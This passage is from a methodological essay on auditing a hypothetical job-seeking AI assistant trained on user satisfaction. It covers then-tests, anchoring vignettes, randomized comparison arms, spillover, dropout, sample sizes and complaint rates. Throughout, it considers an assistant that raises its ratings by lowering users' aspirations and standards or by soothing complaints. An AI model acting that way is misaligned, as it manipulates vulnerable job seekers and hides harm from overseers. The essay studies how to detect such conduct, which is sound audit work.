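| Satisfaction-trained assistant | 5.0 | 7.0 | 5.9 | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| Comparison arm | 5.0 | 6.5 | 5.4 | 1.5 | 1.1 |

According to the then-test, both groups gained equally, and the half-point gap between them comes entirely from the first group now rating January more generously. The comparison group's rating of January also shifted, by 0.4 points, so the auditor can attribute only 0.5 of the first group's 0.9-point shift to the training.

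This works only if people remember January accurately. According to one theory that Vanier and colleagues describe, people infer a past state from their present one and their belief about whether it has changed, rather than retrieving it directly. People who expect a skill to have improved when it hasn't will therefore remember being worse at it than they were.

Errors that affect both groups equally cancel out. But the trained assistant may have learned to tell users how much they have improved. If this made them remember January as half a point worse, they would rate it 5.4 instead of 5.9. Their then-test gain would rise to 1.6, and the auditor would mistake the extra half point for real improvement caused by the training.

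*Critical examination of current response shift methods* (Sébille, Lix and colleagues, 2021) adds other possible distortions, such as people's wish to justify their effort. It examines 11 methods and concludes that none is best and that each result has rival explanations. For example, if patients rate their worst pain lower but their general pain the same, they may have become used to pain or taken a drug that relieves only acute pain. The then-test also assumes that most people shift in the same direction. If the assistant lowered half its users' standards and raised the other half's, the shifts could cancel out in the average.

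### How large the shifts are

Sawatzky, Sajobi and colleagues (2023) reviewed 150 health studies in *Response shift results of quantitative research using patient-reported outcome measures*. Researchers detected at least one response shift in 87% of the studies, but found only 16% of the 4,868 effects they looked for. For the then-test, the median effect was 0.22 standard deviations, and the middle half of the results ran from 0.10 to 0.38. If job ratings vary as much as Stutzer's Swiss life-satisfaction ratings, 0.22 standard deviations is about 0.37 points. A median-sized shift in only one group could therefore account for most of the half-point gap.

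The true typical size is probably smaller. The reviewers could obtain sizes for only 1,130 effects, and researchers had detected response shift in 47.5% of these, so the median is skewed toward cases where they found it. Researchers using the then-test reported recalibration in 39% of the effects they examined, compared with 16% for those who used structural equation models to detect changes in how a person's answers to different questions relate to each other. Faulty memory may explain part of this difference, although the studies also covered different patients and questionnaires.

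### Circumstances and feelings

Even with perfect memory, the standard then-test can't tell a lower standard from a scale shift. In the earlier example, any of three changes could explain Ana's rise from 5 to 7. The auditor could ask her two questions about January: how she would rate her January job by today's standards, and how satisfied she felt in January, expressed on the scale as she uses it today. With perfect memory, she would answer as follows:

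| What changed | January job, by today's standards | January feeling, on today's scale |
|---|---|---|
| Pay rose to €2,200 | 5 | 5 |
| Reference point fell to €1,800 | 7 | 5 |
| Scale shift | 7 | 7 |

In the second row, Ana now thinks €1,800 is enough, but she remembers being disappointed with it. In the third row, she felt as disappointed in January as she does now, and would now call that feeling a 7. The two answers together would identify each cause.

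Real people may not distinguish between the two questions. The economist Richard Easterlin argued that people who try to recall how satisfied they were assess their past circumstances instead of their past feelings. If he is right, Ana will give the same answer to both questions, and the second and third rows will look alike.

### Rescaling of life satisfaction

Economists face the same ambiguity when they study whole countries. Average life satisfaction has barely risen in many countries during decades of economic growth, a pattern known as the Easterlin paradox. People's standards may have risen with their incomes, so that they feel no better. Or they may feel better but grade their lives more strictly, which economists call rescaling. Prati and Senik (2026), in *Is It Possible to Raise National Happiness?*, consider the two explanations "observationally equivalent". They work out what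 the trend would look like if rescaling were the explanation, but don't try to measure how much each contributes.

Their method uses people's ratings of both their present and past satisfaction. In the simplest version, which Prati and Senik presented in 2024, the correction over one period is:

corrected score = score now + (score then − remembered score) − *m*

Here *m* corrects for memory error and is positive if people tend to remember the past as worse than it was. For example, if someone's score rises from 5 to 7, they remember the earlier period as a 6, and *m* is 0.2, the corrected score is 7 + (5 − 6) − 0.2 = 5.8. The corrected rise is therefore 0.8 points instead of 2.

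Corrected this way, Americans' wellbeing scores rose substantially between the 1950s and the early 2000s. An auditor will be more interested in two cases where the uncorrected scores hid a decline. Life satisfaction hardly changed worldwide in 2020, during the pandemic, and Ukrainians reported about the same average in 2023 as in 2018, despite the Russian invasion, but the corrected scores fell in both cases. Prati and Senik think people's aspirations shrank in 2020, so their ratings barely changed while their happiness declined.

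In support of their method, they report that life events explain 1.5 to 2 times as much of the variation in corrected scores as in raw ones. But this would also happen if people inferred their past satisfaction from those events. Someone who has lost a job may reason that she must have been happier before, whether or not she was. Her corrected score would then follow her circumstances closely because she had used them to construct her memory.

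All these subtractions also assume that every step on the scale is the same size. Prati and Senik cite experiments that support this. In one, people who sorted ages into five labels from "young" to "old" divided a lifetime into equal 15-year intervals. But Fabian, Kaiser and colleagues (2024) used long interviews to examine how people answer, and in *Evidence Against the Simple Validity of Life Satisfaction Scales* they challenge standard assumptions about the scales, including equal steps.

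The wording of a scale can also tie its meaning to people's aspirations. The Cantril ladder, a common life-satisfaction question, asks people to place themselves between the worst and "the best possible life for you". If Nadia stops thinking of laboratory work as possible for her, the top of her scale changes, and she places the care home higher on it. An auditor who subtracted every scale shift as noise would therefore subtract some of the suppression too.

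An auditor can ask people in January to describe the work situations they would rate 0 and 10, then show them their descriptions in July and ask them to rate those situations again. If Nadia described a laboratory job as a 10 in January and gives it a 6 in July, the auditor can ask her why. The auditor can then rely on a written record of what she wanted instead of her memory of how she felt.

### Anchoring vignettes

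Another approach avoids relying on memory by asking people to rate someone else. In *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research*, King, Murray and colleagues (2004) developed anchoring vignettes for problems like Sen's comparison of Kerala and Bihar. The vignettes are short descriptions of invented people. Everyone rates the same invented people, so differences between the ratings should reflect differences in how respondents use the scale.

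They tested the method on political efficacy, or how much say people think they have in government. Respondents first rated their own say on a five-point scale from "no say at all" to "unlimited say". They then used the same scale to rate how much say each of five invented people had in getting clean drinking water, which all five lacked. These people ranged from Alison, whose neighbors support an opposition candidate who has promised to fix the problem and seems likely to win, to Moses, who can't vote, thinks nobody in government cares, and "suffers in silence".

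The simplest correction replaces each person's answer with its position among their own ratings of the invented people. With one invented person, there are three positions: below, equal and above. With five, there are eleven, from below Moses to above Alison. Two people who both answer "some say" can end up far apart on this new scale if they rated the invented people differently.

The surveys covered 430 people in two Chinese provinces and 551 in three Mexican ones. In the raw answers, the Chinese respondents reported more say than the Mexicans, although Mexicans had recently voted out their ruling party in an election widely regarded as free and fair, and nothing similar had happened in China. But the Chinese respondents also rated the invented people more generously, and were more likely to call a low level of influence "little say" where Mexicans called it "no say at all". After the correction,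 the ranking reversed, and 40% of the Chinese respondents placed themselves below Moses.

In a statistical model that adjusted for age, sex and education, the Chinese respondents' estimated efficacy was 0.67 units higher than the Mexicans' before the correction and 0.36 units lower after it. One unit is the standard deviation of efficacy that the model assumes among otherwise similar people.

King and colleagues could check this result only against what they knew of the two countries, because no independent measure of political efficacy exists. For eyesight, they could compare people's own reports with an eye chart test. In surveys in China and Slovakia, the reports showed almost no difference between the countries, but the test showed that the Chinese respondents saw considerably worse. Correcting the reports with vignettes moved the comparison toward the eye chart result.

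The method depends on two assumptions. **Response consistency** means that people use the answer options in the same way when rating themselves as when rating the invented people. **Vignette equivalence** means that everyone understands the described situation in the same way, apart from random error. The second assumption failed unexpectedly in tests of a health question in sub-Saharan Africa, where some people thought that anyone who would even consider running 20 kilometers must be peculiar or even mentally ill, and so less healthy than someone who could run only five.

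### When the correction removes the evidence

For an audit, the correction can remove the very thing the auditor is looking for. Suppose Ana also rates the job of Marta, an invented woman with the same pay, hours and contract that Ana had in January. In January she gives both jobs a 5. By July she gives her own a 7, and her rating of Marta's job depends on what changed:

| What changed | Ana's own job | Marta's job | Corrected result |
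|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's pay rose | 5 → 7 | 5 → 5 | Better off |
| Her standards fell for everyone's jobs | 5 → 7 | 5 → 7 | No change |
| Her standards fell only for herself | 5 → 7 | 5 → 5 | Better off |
| Scale shift | 5 → 7 | 5 → 7 | No change |

The corrected result in the second row is accurate, because Ana's job is no better. But an auditor who reported only corrected scores would conclude that the training had no effect, even though it lowered what Ana considers acceptable for anyone. The rise in Marta's rating is the evidence of that change, so the auditor has to report it separately before correcting the scores. If the assistant's users come to rate the same invented jobs higher than the comparison group does, the training has changed either their standards or their use of the scale.

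Zhou (2023), in *Do people in authoritarian countries have lower standards when evaluating their governments?*, treats lower standards as the finding rather than a nuisance to correct. Using vignettes in China, Vietnam, Russia, Mexico and the United States, Zhou found that people in authoritarian countries tended to apply lower standards when reporting political trust and government responsiveness. This may help explain why they think well of their governments. The first survey couldn't show what had lowered the standards. After comparing Beijing with Taipei and looking at Taiwan's economic history, Zhou concluded that the cause was probably fast economic growth rather than authoritarian rule. An auditor with randomly assigned groups can more confidently attribute a difference in standards to the training.

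To separate the second row from the fourth, the auditor can add invented people whose problems have nothing to do with work, such as a tenant with a noisy flat. If users also rate the tenant's situation more generously than the comparison group does, they are probably giving higher numbers to everything. If they are more generous only about jobs, lower standards become a more likely explanation. This test is not conclusive, because people can change how they use the scale for one subject and not another.

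The case in the third row is more dangerous, because the correction makes suppression look like real improvement, and it is also quite plausible. An assistant that tells Nadia that people in her position are happier once they stop chasing their old job may lower her standards for herself without changing what she thinks a locally trained technician deserves. Response consistency would then fail, so the vignettes would miss the change. Payroll records would show that her pay hadn't risen to match her rating, but they can't show whose standards fell.

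The auditor can test for this with two versions of a vignette about a trained laboratory technician who works in a care home for €1,900 a month. She trained abroad in one version and locally in the other. A random half of each group reads each version. If the assistant's users rate the job more favorably than the comparison group does only when the technician trained abroad, the assistant's training has probably lowered their standards for people like Nadia. With 1,000 people reading each version in each group, the audit has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.18 standard deviations. The test would still miss a user who has lowered her standards only for herself.

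Vignettes are too unreliable for correcting one person's rating over time. In *Challenges and lessons learned from using anchoring vignettes* (2020), Topp, Heesen and colleagues asked 100 people with multiple sclerosis or psoriasis to rate 16 descriptions of invented patients, and 93 of them rated the same descriptions again three to six months later. Agreement between a person's two ratings was poor for nine descriptions and only fair for the other seven, although the average rating changed significantly for just three. Topp and colleagues doubt that vignettes are suitable for studying response shift, at least with these patients and this questionnaire.

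As with pay aspirations, group averages are more reliable than individual ratings. An individual's ratings in that study typically changed by about 20 points on a 100-point scale, but with 2,000 people in each group, the auditor could estimate the difference in average change to within about 1.3 points. A bigger worry is that people in the study's pilot tests who had never experienced the problem described were less likely to judge an invented patient as they would judge themselves. The invented workers should therefore have jobs that the respondents have done or seriously considered.

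## Building a comparison with people the system has not influenced

Pay, aspirations and vignette ratings can all change over six months for reasons unrelated to the assistant, so the auditor needs to know how they changed among people the system hasn't influenced. Comparing users' later answers only with their answers at sign-up is easier but misleading, because many people sign up soon after losing a job and would probably recover somewhat whatever advice they got. In the then-test example, users' satisfaction rose by 2.0 points between January and July, while the comparison group's rose by 1.5. A before-and-after comparison would attribute all 2.0 points to the satisfaction training instead of 0.5.

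### Aspirations that fall on their own

Two studies of slum households in El Salvador, Mexico and Uruguay show how much satisfaction and aspirations can change. TECHO, a Latin American charity, was building basic houses of 18 square meters for families whose homes were often made of plastic and cardboard. It couldn't afford one for everybody, so it held a lottery among 2,373 eligible households in 74 slums. Because it also had to build in two phases, by the follow-up survey the winners in 29 slums had had their houses for about 24 months, and those in the other 45 for about 16.

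Galiani, Gertler and Undurraga (2015) found in *The Half-Life of Happiness* that, after 16 months, people who won a house in a lottery were about 40% more likely than those who lost to be satisfied with their quality of life. In the slums where winners had had their houses for 24 months, about 60% of this gain had disappeared, although the houses had not deteriorated.

In *Aspiration Adaptation in Resource-Constrained Environments* (2018), the same economists found that after 16 months, losers in urban slums were 56% more likely than winners to want a better house in the same slum. After 24 months the difference had disappeared, but the losers' houses were no better. Galiani and colleagues think the losers raised their hopes when they saw their neighbors' new houses and lowered them again when they couldn't afford one. In their model the gap shrinks by 38% a month, which would halve it in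 about six weeks.

If somebody had launched a housing assistant in those slums at month 16 and surveyed the losers eight months later, the losers would have wanted less than before, and anyone making a before-and-after comparison would have blamed the assistant. The evidence for this drift has a weakness, because the follow-up survey visited each slum only once. The economists therefore infer the drift by comparing slums from the two phases, which had looked alike before the building started.

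Repeated use of an assistant can also change people, whatever the assistant was trained to do. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) asked 992 people to talk to a language model about relationships every day for five days. The model used personal information about some participants but not others. How competent, useful and close the model seemed to people changed over the week, mostly because of repeated exposure rather than personalization. Without the group that received no personalization, the researchers could have mistaken the effect of five conversations for an effect of personalization.

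### Three designs, from strongest to weakest

**Random assignment.** The auditor randomly assigns new job seekers to groups before their first conversation. The groups then differ only by chance in age, savings, temperament, local labor markets and advice from other chatbots. The auditor should compare everyone by assigned group, including those who hardly used the assistant. Galiani and colleagues compared households this way, including the roughly 15% of lottery winners who never got a house because they couldn't pay their 10% share of the cost. Comparing by assignment makes the estimated effect smaller than the effect on actual users, but comparing only the people who used the assistant would undo the randomization.

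A service that insists on giving everyone the new assistant can still stagger the rollout, introducing the assistant at a few job centers at a time, in random order, and comparing centers that have it with centers still waiting. The auditor needs job seekers to stay on the version they started with for at least six months, or the comparison group will disappear before its satisfaction rating is due. People who know that a better assistant is coming may also put off their job search. TECHO avoided this problem by telling people who weren't selected for a house that they wouldn't get one later.

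TECHO's phases were a weaker kind of staggered rollout because their order wasn't random. TECHO built first in the slums where volunteers finished their census soonest. The researchers checked that early and late slums were similar in size, income, housing, satisfaction and distance from TECHO's office. These checks are reassuring, but they can't rule out unmeasured differences.

**Matched groups.** If the assistant is already available to everyone, the auditor can compare people who chose to use it with similar people who didn't. But people's reasons for choosing it may also affect their aspirations. Suppose 60% of users were already discouraged when they signed up, compared with 30% of non-users, and discouraged people want to earn €300 less a month than others. Users will want €90 less on average (0.3 × €300) even if the assistant has no effect. Matching on age, occupation and past pay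 won't remove this gap unless the auditor also matches on how discouraged people were at the start.

### Which comparison arm

Random assignment shows the effect of one thing compared with another, so the auditor has to decide what the alternative should be.

| Comparison arm | What the difference includes | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| No assistant | Everything the assistant does, including the effect of having something to talk to | The service withholds help, and people may turn to other chatbots |
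| Human adviser | Replacing a person with the trained assistant | Advisers differ in time, warmth and knowledge, and may lower aspirations themselves |
| Same model without satisfaction training | The satisfaction training alone | Both versions may lower aspirations, and the comparison can't show it |

The third arm, which uses the ordinary model, suits the main question about the job assistant because the groups differ only in whether their assistant had the satisfaction training. It also lets everyone have an assistant. However, if the ordinary model already tells foreign-trained technicians to be realistic, and the satisfaction training doesn't change this, the two groups will look the same even though both have lowered their aspirations. Adding 500 job seekers with no assistant would help reveal this. Comparing them with the 2,000 users of the trained assistant would give the audit an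 80% chance of detecting a 6% difference in the income people call sufficient.

A trial of personal advice from AI shows how much the choice of comparison group matters. For *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) recruited a representative sample of 2,302 people in the UK. Eight randomly assigned groups spent 20 minutes discussing their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o, then a popular chatbot model. These groups used versions of the model that differed in how cautious their instructions were, whether they gave specific suggestions and whether they had personal information about the user. A ninth group talked to the same model about hobbies.

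About 95% of people answered a follow-up survey two to three weeks later. In the advice groups, 75.6% said they had followed the advice, compared with 59.5% in the hobby group. Personal advice had briefly lowered wellbeing, but at follow-up, wellbeing in the advice groups was no better or worse than in the hobby group.

The trial compared two kinds of conversation with a chatbot, so it can't show whether either was better than none. The result also doesn't rule out small effects. If the nine groups were about the same size, a simple comparison of the advice groups with the hobby group could reliably detect only differences of about 0.19 standard deviations or more. In Stutzer's Swiss data, a 20% fall in sufficient income is associated with a gain of about 0.05. One conversation is also much less exposure than six months of job advice. Finally, equal wellbeing scores don't show whether people's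 aspirations changed.

### Natural shifts and limits on influence

Researchers on recommender systems, which choose what videos or products to show people, proposed a version of this comparison before chat assistants became common. They faced the same problem, because a system that maximizes clicks can get more of them by making its users' preferences easier to satisfy. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposes comparing the shifts that a recommender induces with "natural" ones. Ideally, these would be the changes in a user who could see all the content and choose freely. No such user exists, so the paper instead uses the shifts expected under a recommender that picks items at random.

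Their measure of the difference is:

distance = sum over *t* of the expected value of (*x*ₜ · *u*ₜ − *x*ₜ · *n*ₜ)

*x*ₜ describes the item the user picks at step *t*, *u*ₜ represents the user's preferences under the recommender being tested, and *n*ₜ represents what those preferences would have been under the random one. The dot means multiplying the matching entries and adding them up, which gives the item's value to the user. A large distance means people like what they get much more than they would have if the system had not changed their preferences.

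Suppose Nadia, the laboratory technician, would naturally value laboratory work at 9 and care work at 4. After talking to an assistant that offers only care work, she values them at 3 and 8. The distance at that step is 8 − 4 = 4. If the assistant instead puts her off laboratory work without making care work more attractive, the values are 3 and 4, and the distance is zero because the formula considers only the items she picks. An auditor who used this formula would miss the loss of any aspiration that the assistant never offered to fulfill, and should compare aspirations directly instead.

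Carroll and colleagues also used the idea in training. Their penalized objective adds two terms to the usual reward:

*x*ₜ · *u*ₜ + *a*(*x*ₜ · *u*₀) + *c*(*x*ₜ · *n*ₜ)

The recommender now also earns reward for items that the user would have valued with her initial preferences, *u*₀, or her natural ones. The weights *a* and *c* set how much these extra terms count. In a simulation, a recommender trained without them scored 7.49 by users' current preferences, −0.08 by their initial ones and −1.09 by their natural ones. A recommender trained with them scored 5.28, 6.21 and 4.57 on the same three measures. It lost some engagement but left users much closer to where they would have been without its influence. The researchers designed the simulated users to make manipulation rewarding, so these figures don't measure how common manipulation is.

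The natural path is hard to estimate. Nobody observes preferences, so the method has to assume how they relate to choices, and then predict how people would respond to a recommender they have never used. The random recommender also influences people. *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models* (Curmei, Haupt and colleagues, 2022) includes a model in which people come to like what they see, and each item moves their preferences a fixed fraction of the way toward it. If that fraction is a tenth, ten random items will on average move a person 65% of the way toward the average item (1 − 0.9¹⁰). If most vacancies are poorly paid, a random list would then pull job seekers toward poorly paid work. In another of the paper's models, people's enjoyment returns to a baseline whatever they see. The "natural" path therefore depends on the psychology the modeler assumes.

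A randomized comparison arm replaces this prediction with an observation. The auditor still has to decide how much difference is too much, and Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, propose a way to write such a limit down. They compare a system with a baseline and define the gap at time *t* as:

Δ(*t*) = distance between average preferences under the system and under the baseline

The system must then meet two conditions:

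Δ(0) + Δ(1) + … + Δ(*T*) ≤ *B*, and Δ(*t*) ≤ *δ* at every *t*

*B* is a budget for cumulative influence. *δ* limits how large the gap can become, because Δ(*t*) is the whole gap at time *t*. Kanwal and Tran instead describe *δ* as a limit on the speed of change.

Suppose the pay that trained users want falls behind the comparison group's by another €20 each month. Over six months, the monthly gap grows from €20 to €120, and the gaps add up to €420. If the gap had been €120 every month, the total would have been €720. The budget therefore penalizes early and lasting influence more heavily, which seems right for people who are making decisions throughout.

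Random error also uses up part of the budget, because a distance can't be negative, so errors from different months add up instead of cancelling out. With 2,000 people in each group and the pay answers described earlier, the monthly gap would have a standard error of about €11 after adjusting for sign-up answers. Even if the training had no effect, the measured gap would average €9 a month and total about €54 over six months. The limit also applies to averages, so opposite changes in different users can cancel out, as they can in the then-test.

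Kanwal and Tran don't say how to set *B* or *δ*, how to measure the distance or which baseline to use. They suggest minimal intervention in some settings and a human tutor in education, and they accept that a no-intervention baseline is inadequate where people's current path reflects discrimination or addiction. Nadia, for example, may have set her hopes too low before she met the assistant because employers had turned her away for years. An assistant that raised her hopes, or told her the truth about wages, would use up the same budget as one that lowered them. A breach is therefore a reason to apply the four questions about accuracy, reach, gain and endorsement, but it doesn't answer them.

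### When the two groups meet

Job seekers in the same town talk to each other. If someone who uses the assistant tells a friend in the comparison group that nobody hires people with foreign diplomas, the friend's aspirations may fall too, which would shrink the difference between the groups. Suppose the assistant lowers its users' pay aspirations by 20% and these conversations lower the comparison group's by 5%. The auditor will measure a fall of only about 16%, since 0.80 / 0.95 = 0.84.

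Spillover can also exaggerate the effect, so an auditor can't assume in advance which way it will bias the comparison. In the TECHO lottery, the gap between winners and losers seems to have come mainly from the losers, who wanted more because their neighbors had won. Galiani and colleagues infer this because winners' aspirations stayed the same while the gap opened up, but they can't be sure because they had no slums without winners. In rural slums they found no such gap, perhaps because the new houses were too far beyond what the losers could imagine affording. They also mention a study of Mexico by Undurraga in which living closer to winners lowered people's housing aspirations.

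The system can also affect the comparison group through competition for jobs. If trained users accept the first offer they get, they leave more of the better vacancies to the comparison group, whose pay may then rise for that reason alone.

The auditor can limit spillover by randomizing whole job centers, but people at the same center resemble each other, so each additional person there adds less information. The usual correction multiplies the required sample by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of people per center and *ρ* is the share of the variation in answers that lies between centers. With 40 centers of 100 people and a *ρ* of 0.02, the factor is 2.98, so the 4,000 job seekers provide about as much information as 1,340 would if randomized individually.

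A mixed design measures the spillover instead. Some centers give the trained assistant to nobody, and others give it to a randomly chosen half of their job seekers. If people without the assistant have different aspirations in the two kinds of center, its influence has spread. The housing experiment lacked this comparison.

### People who drop out

People who stop answering surveys can produce the pattern the auditor is looking for. Suppose a tenth of the trained assistant's users get tired of its advice and ignore the six-month survey. If they want €600 more a month than the users who answer, and are two points less satisfied, leaving them out makes average aspirations look €60 lower and average satisfaction 0.2 points higher, even though no one's aspirations or satisfaction has changed.

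An interviewer should therefore follow up everyone the auditor assigned, including people who have deleted the app or found work. Payroll records cover most of those who can't be reached. The auditor should also compare how many people are missing from each group and what those people wanted when they signed up. Two groups missing similar numbers of people could still differ, because one assistant might lose its most ambitious users and the other its least ambitious.

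Even when similar shares of each group leave a study, the rate of missing answers to a single question can differ between groups. In the TECHO study, only 6% of lottery winners and 7% of losers left the sample, but a data collection problem in El Salvador left 43% of losers without an answer about their quality of life, compared with about 7% of winners. Galiani and colleagues counted 84 of the missing losers as satisfied. This lowered the initial gain attributed to the houses from 26 percentage points to about 20, but hardly changed the share of the gain that later disappeared.

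An auditor can check how much missing answers matter by assuming the worst about everyone who didn't respond. Suppose 5% of each group didn't answer, as in the trial by Luettgau and colleagues, and the observed averages are 7.0 for trained users and 6.5 for comparison users. If all the missing trained users would have answered 0 and all the missing comparison users 10, the averages become 6.65 and 6.68, and the half-point gap disappears. Such an extreme case is unlikely, but it shows that even a few missing people can put a result of this size in doubt.

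### How many people the audit needs

To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two equal groups, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the auditor needs approximately:

people per group = 15.7 × (standard deviation / difference)²

The number 15.7 is 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 comes from the false-alarm risk and 0.84 from the chance of detection.

In Stutzer's data, a 20% fall in sufficient income goes with 0.086 more points of satisfaction. If satisfaction has a standard deviation of 1.7, the audit needs 15.7 × (1.7 / 0.086)², or about 6,100 people per group, to detect a difference this small.

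The audit needs far fewer people to detect the fall in sufficient income itself. World Database of Happiness' *Study Stutzer (2004)* gives an average answer of 4,422 francs and a standard deviation of 1,939. If the answers have the skewed shape typical of incomes, their natural logarithms have a standard deviation of about 0.42. A 20% fall is a change of 0.223 on that scale, so the audit needs 15.7 × (0.42 / 0.223)², or about 56 people per group.

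| What the auditor compares | If every user's sufficient income falls by 20% | If this happens to one user in ten |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | 6,100 per group | 610,000 per group |
| Sufficient income | 56 per group | 5,600 per group |

Detecting an effect on satisfaction takes about a hundred times as many people as detecting one on sufficient income, because satisfaction is only weakly linked to wanting less and is also affected by everything else in people's lives. With 2,000 people per group, the job-assistant audit could detect a fall of less than 4% in sufficient income, but it could detect a difference in satisfaction only if it were at least 0.15 points. This is another reason to ask people directly what they want.

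Groups of 56 are still too small to rely on. They could reveal a 20% fall, but the 95% range around the estimate would run from about 6% to 32%, so the auditor couldn't tell whether the effect was slight or severe. With 2,000 per group, the range would be 18% to 22%. The right-hand column is another reason for a large trial, because training may teach an assistant to discourage only the users who are susceptible to discouragement.

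Akbulut and colleagues planned for 380 people per group, which gives at least a 90% chance of detecting a difference of 0.30 standard deviations. In the job-assistant audit, that would be a 12% fall in sufficient income or a satisfaction gap of 0.51 points. A trial of that size would therefore be adequate for detecting a broad loss of aspirations but almost useless for detecting the accompanying satisfaction effect.

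Adjusting for people's answers at sign-up reduces the number of people the audit needs. If answers at sign-up and six months correlate at *r*, the adjustment multiplies the required number by 1 − *r*², so a correlation of 0.6 would cut 6,100 to about 3,900. If 10% of people will drop out, the auditor has to recruit about 11% more, but the extra recruits don't correct the bias that dropout causes.

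### What the auditor needs access to

An auditor can't do most of this from outside the service. The auditor should arrange the following access before the trial starts, because nobody can recover a missing sign-up interview or a deleted model afterwards.

| Access | Why the auditor needs it |
|---|---|
| Control of the lottery and a record of every assignment | To prevent staff from moving promising or difficult job seekers between groups |
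| Both versions of the assistant, kept unchanged, with a log of any repairs | To know what each group used, and to test the two versions on the same questions |
| The reward, the training data and the dates of training | To confirm that the versions differ only in satisfaction training, and which measures the developers used |
| Permission to interview people before their first conversation and after they leave | To measure aspirations before the assistant can affect them, and to follow up dropouts |
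| Conversations and displayed vacancies for both groups | To find out what advice and options each person received |
| Payroll, contract and benefit records, linked under privacy rules | To check conditions even for people who ignore the surveys |
| Separate storage for held-out answers | To keep the developers from training on them |
| A guarantee that the comparison arm will continue for a year, and the right to publish | To see effects that appear or fade after six months, whatever they show |

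The service may hesitate over the last item, because if the trained assistant has higher ratings at six months, managers will want to give it to everyone. But an auditor who visited the slums only at month 16 would have reported that losing the lottery had made people more ambitious, and one who visited only at month 24 would have found no difference. If the service can't keep all 2,000 people in the comparison arm, it could keep a randomly chosen 500. That would be enough to detect a 6% difference in sufficient income at month 12, with the 2,000 people in the other arm still using the trained assistant.

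## Interpreting falls in complaints, requests and exit

Most of the measures so far depend on asking people questions. The employment service also has records of what people do unprompted, such as complaining, asking for help, claiming benefits and leaving. A fall in complaints may reflect a real improvement, but complaints can also fall because users have come to see a problem as normal, don't believe that complaining will help, or can't find the form.

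### Leaving, speaking up and keeping quiet

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman described two ways people can respond when an organization starts to serve them badly. They can leave (exit) or press it to improve (voice). A parent unhappy with a school might move her son elsewhere or start a petition. Loyalty leads some people to stay and speak up even though they could leave. Hirschman thought that easy exit reduces the pressure to speak, so we would expect people to speak up more in an organization they can't leave.

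An early critic, Brian Barry, pointed out that people make two separate choices, whether to leave and whether to speak. So they can also stay and say nothing. This is the hardest response for an auditor to interpret, because contented users and users who have given up both behave this way.

In *Taking Voice Seriously*, Schoppa defends Hirschman's view that people who cannot leave are more likely to act together, and adds that their protests give those in charge information they lacked. People are more willing to join in when they see that others share their complaint. Job seekers who each talk to an assistant in private may never learn that others share theirs, so the employment service could receive few complaints even if it is hard to leave.

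### Four factors in a complaint rate

An auditor can write the complaint rate as a product:

complaints per 100 users = *P* × *R* × *W* × *A*

*P* is the number of problems per 100 users, and *R* is the share of those problems that users recognize. *W* is the share of recognized problems that users are willing to complain about. *A*, for access, is the share of those complaints that reach the service's records. Suppose the service records 6 complaints per 100 users in the comparison arm and 3 per 100 users of the satisfaction-trained assistant. A difference in any one of the four factors could explain the gap.

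| | Problems (*P*) | Recognized (*R*) | Willing (*W*) | Gets through (*A*) | Complaints |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison arm | 20 | 75% | 50% | 80% | 6 |
| Fewer problems | 10 | 75% | 50% | 80% | 3 |
| Less recognition | 20 | 37.5% | 50% | 80% | 3 |
| Less willingness | 20 | 75% | 25% | 80% | 3 |
| Harder process | 20 | 75% | 50% | 40% | 3 |

Lower standards can reduce recognition or willingness. One user may think late payments are normal, while another knows hers is late but no longer feels entitled to better. Losing hope of redress reduces only willingness. Recognition, willingness and access multiply, so if each fell by a fifth, complaints would fall by almost half (0.8³ = 0.51).

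Many people who notice a problem don't complain about it. *Doctors are to blame for perceived medical adverse events*, a population study from Tromsø in Norway, covers 1,116 people who believed that something had gone wrong in medical care. 41% had considered complaining, 28% had complained orally and 11% had complained in writing. Men and women were about equally likely to complain orally, but 14% of women complained in writing, compared with 7% of men. An auditor who counted only written complaints would therefore miss most complaints, and a larger share of men's than women's. For the job assistant, the count should include grievances that users type into the chat, since a soothing reply may be why they never fill in the complaint form.

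### Checking complaints against case files

To find out whether the number of problems has changed, the auditor can give a random sample of case files from each group to reviewers who don't know which group each file comes from. The reviewers look for late payments, lost applications and funded courses that nobody mentioned. If they find problems for 20 users per 100 in both groups, complaints per problem have fallen from 6/20 (30%) to 3/20 (15%).

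A large enough sample of files can rule out the explanation most favorable to the service, that the training halved the number of recorded problems. To explain the fall in complaints, the problem rates of the two groups would have to differ by 10 percentage points. The margin of error on that difference is about 5.5 points with 400 files per group, but 11 points with 100, which is too wide to rule the explanation out.

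The check can't show whether users became less able to recognize problems, less willing to raise them, or less able to access a way of raising them. The problems may also have become less serious, so the reviewers should grade their severity. Some problems, such as a rude interviewer, never appear in a file, and a file that contains only what users told the assistant will omit any problems they didn't notice.

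Complaints and recorded problems may also concern different events. *To what extent are adverse events found in patient records reported* compares a review of hospital records with patients' complaints and claims and staff incident reports. The reviewers found adverse events, meaning harm caused by care, for 441 patients. At least one report involved 348 patients, but only 16 of them were among the 441. Somebody had considered the other 332 patients' situations important enough to report, though the reviewers had found no adverse event.

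The same could happen in the job-assistant audit. Suppose half the complaints in the comparison arm concern problems in the files, and the other half come from people who have misunderstood the benefit rules. If the trained assistant explains the rules better, the second kind disappears. Complaints per problem fall from 30% to 15%, even though people with real problems complain as often as before. The auditor should therefore match each complaint to a file before calculating the ratio.

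### Bad news and silence

Field experiments in England suggest that people can speak up less when they learn that a service is bad. James and Moseley (2014), in *Does Performance Information about Public Services Affect Citizens’ Perceptions, Satisfaction and Voice*, recruited people in the town centers of two districts, one of the best and one of the worst in England at recycling household waste. Each person opened a sealed envelope containing the district's recycling rate, its national rank, both or neither. After answering a survey, they could take part in a 20-to-30-minute consultation that would pass their opinions to the council.

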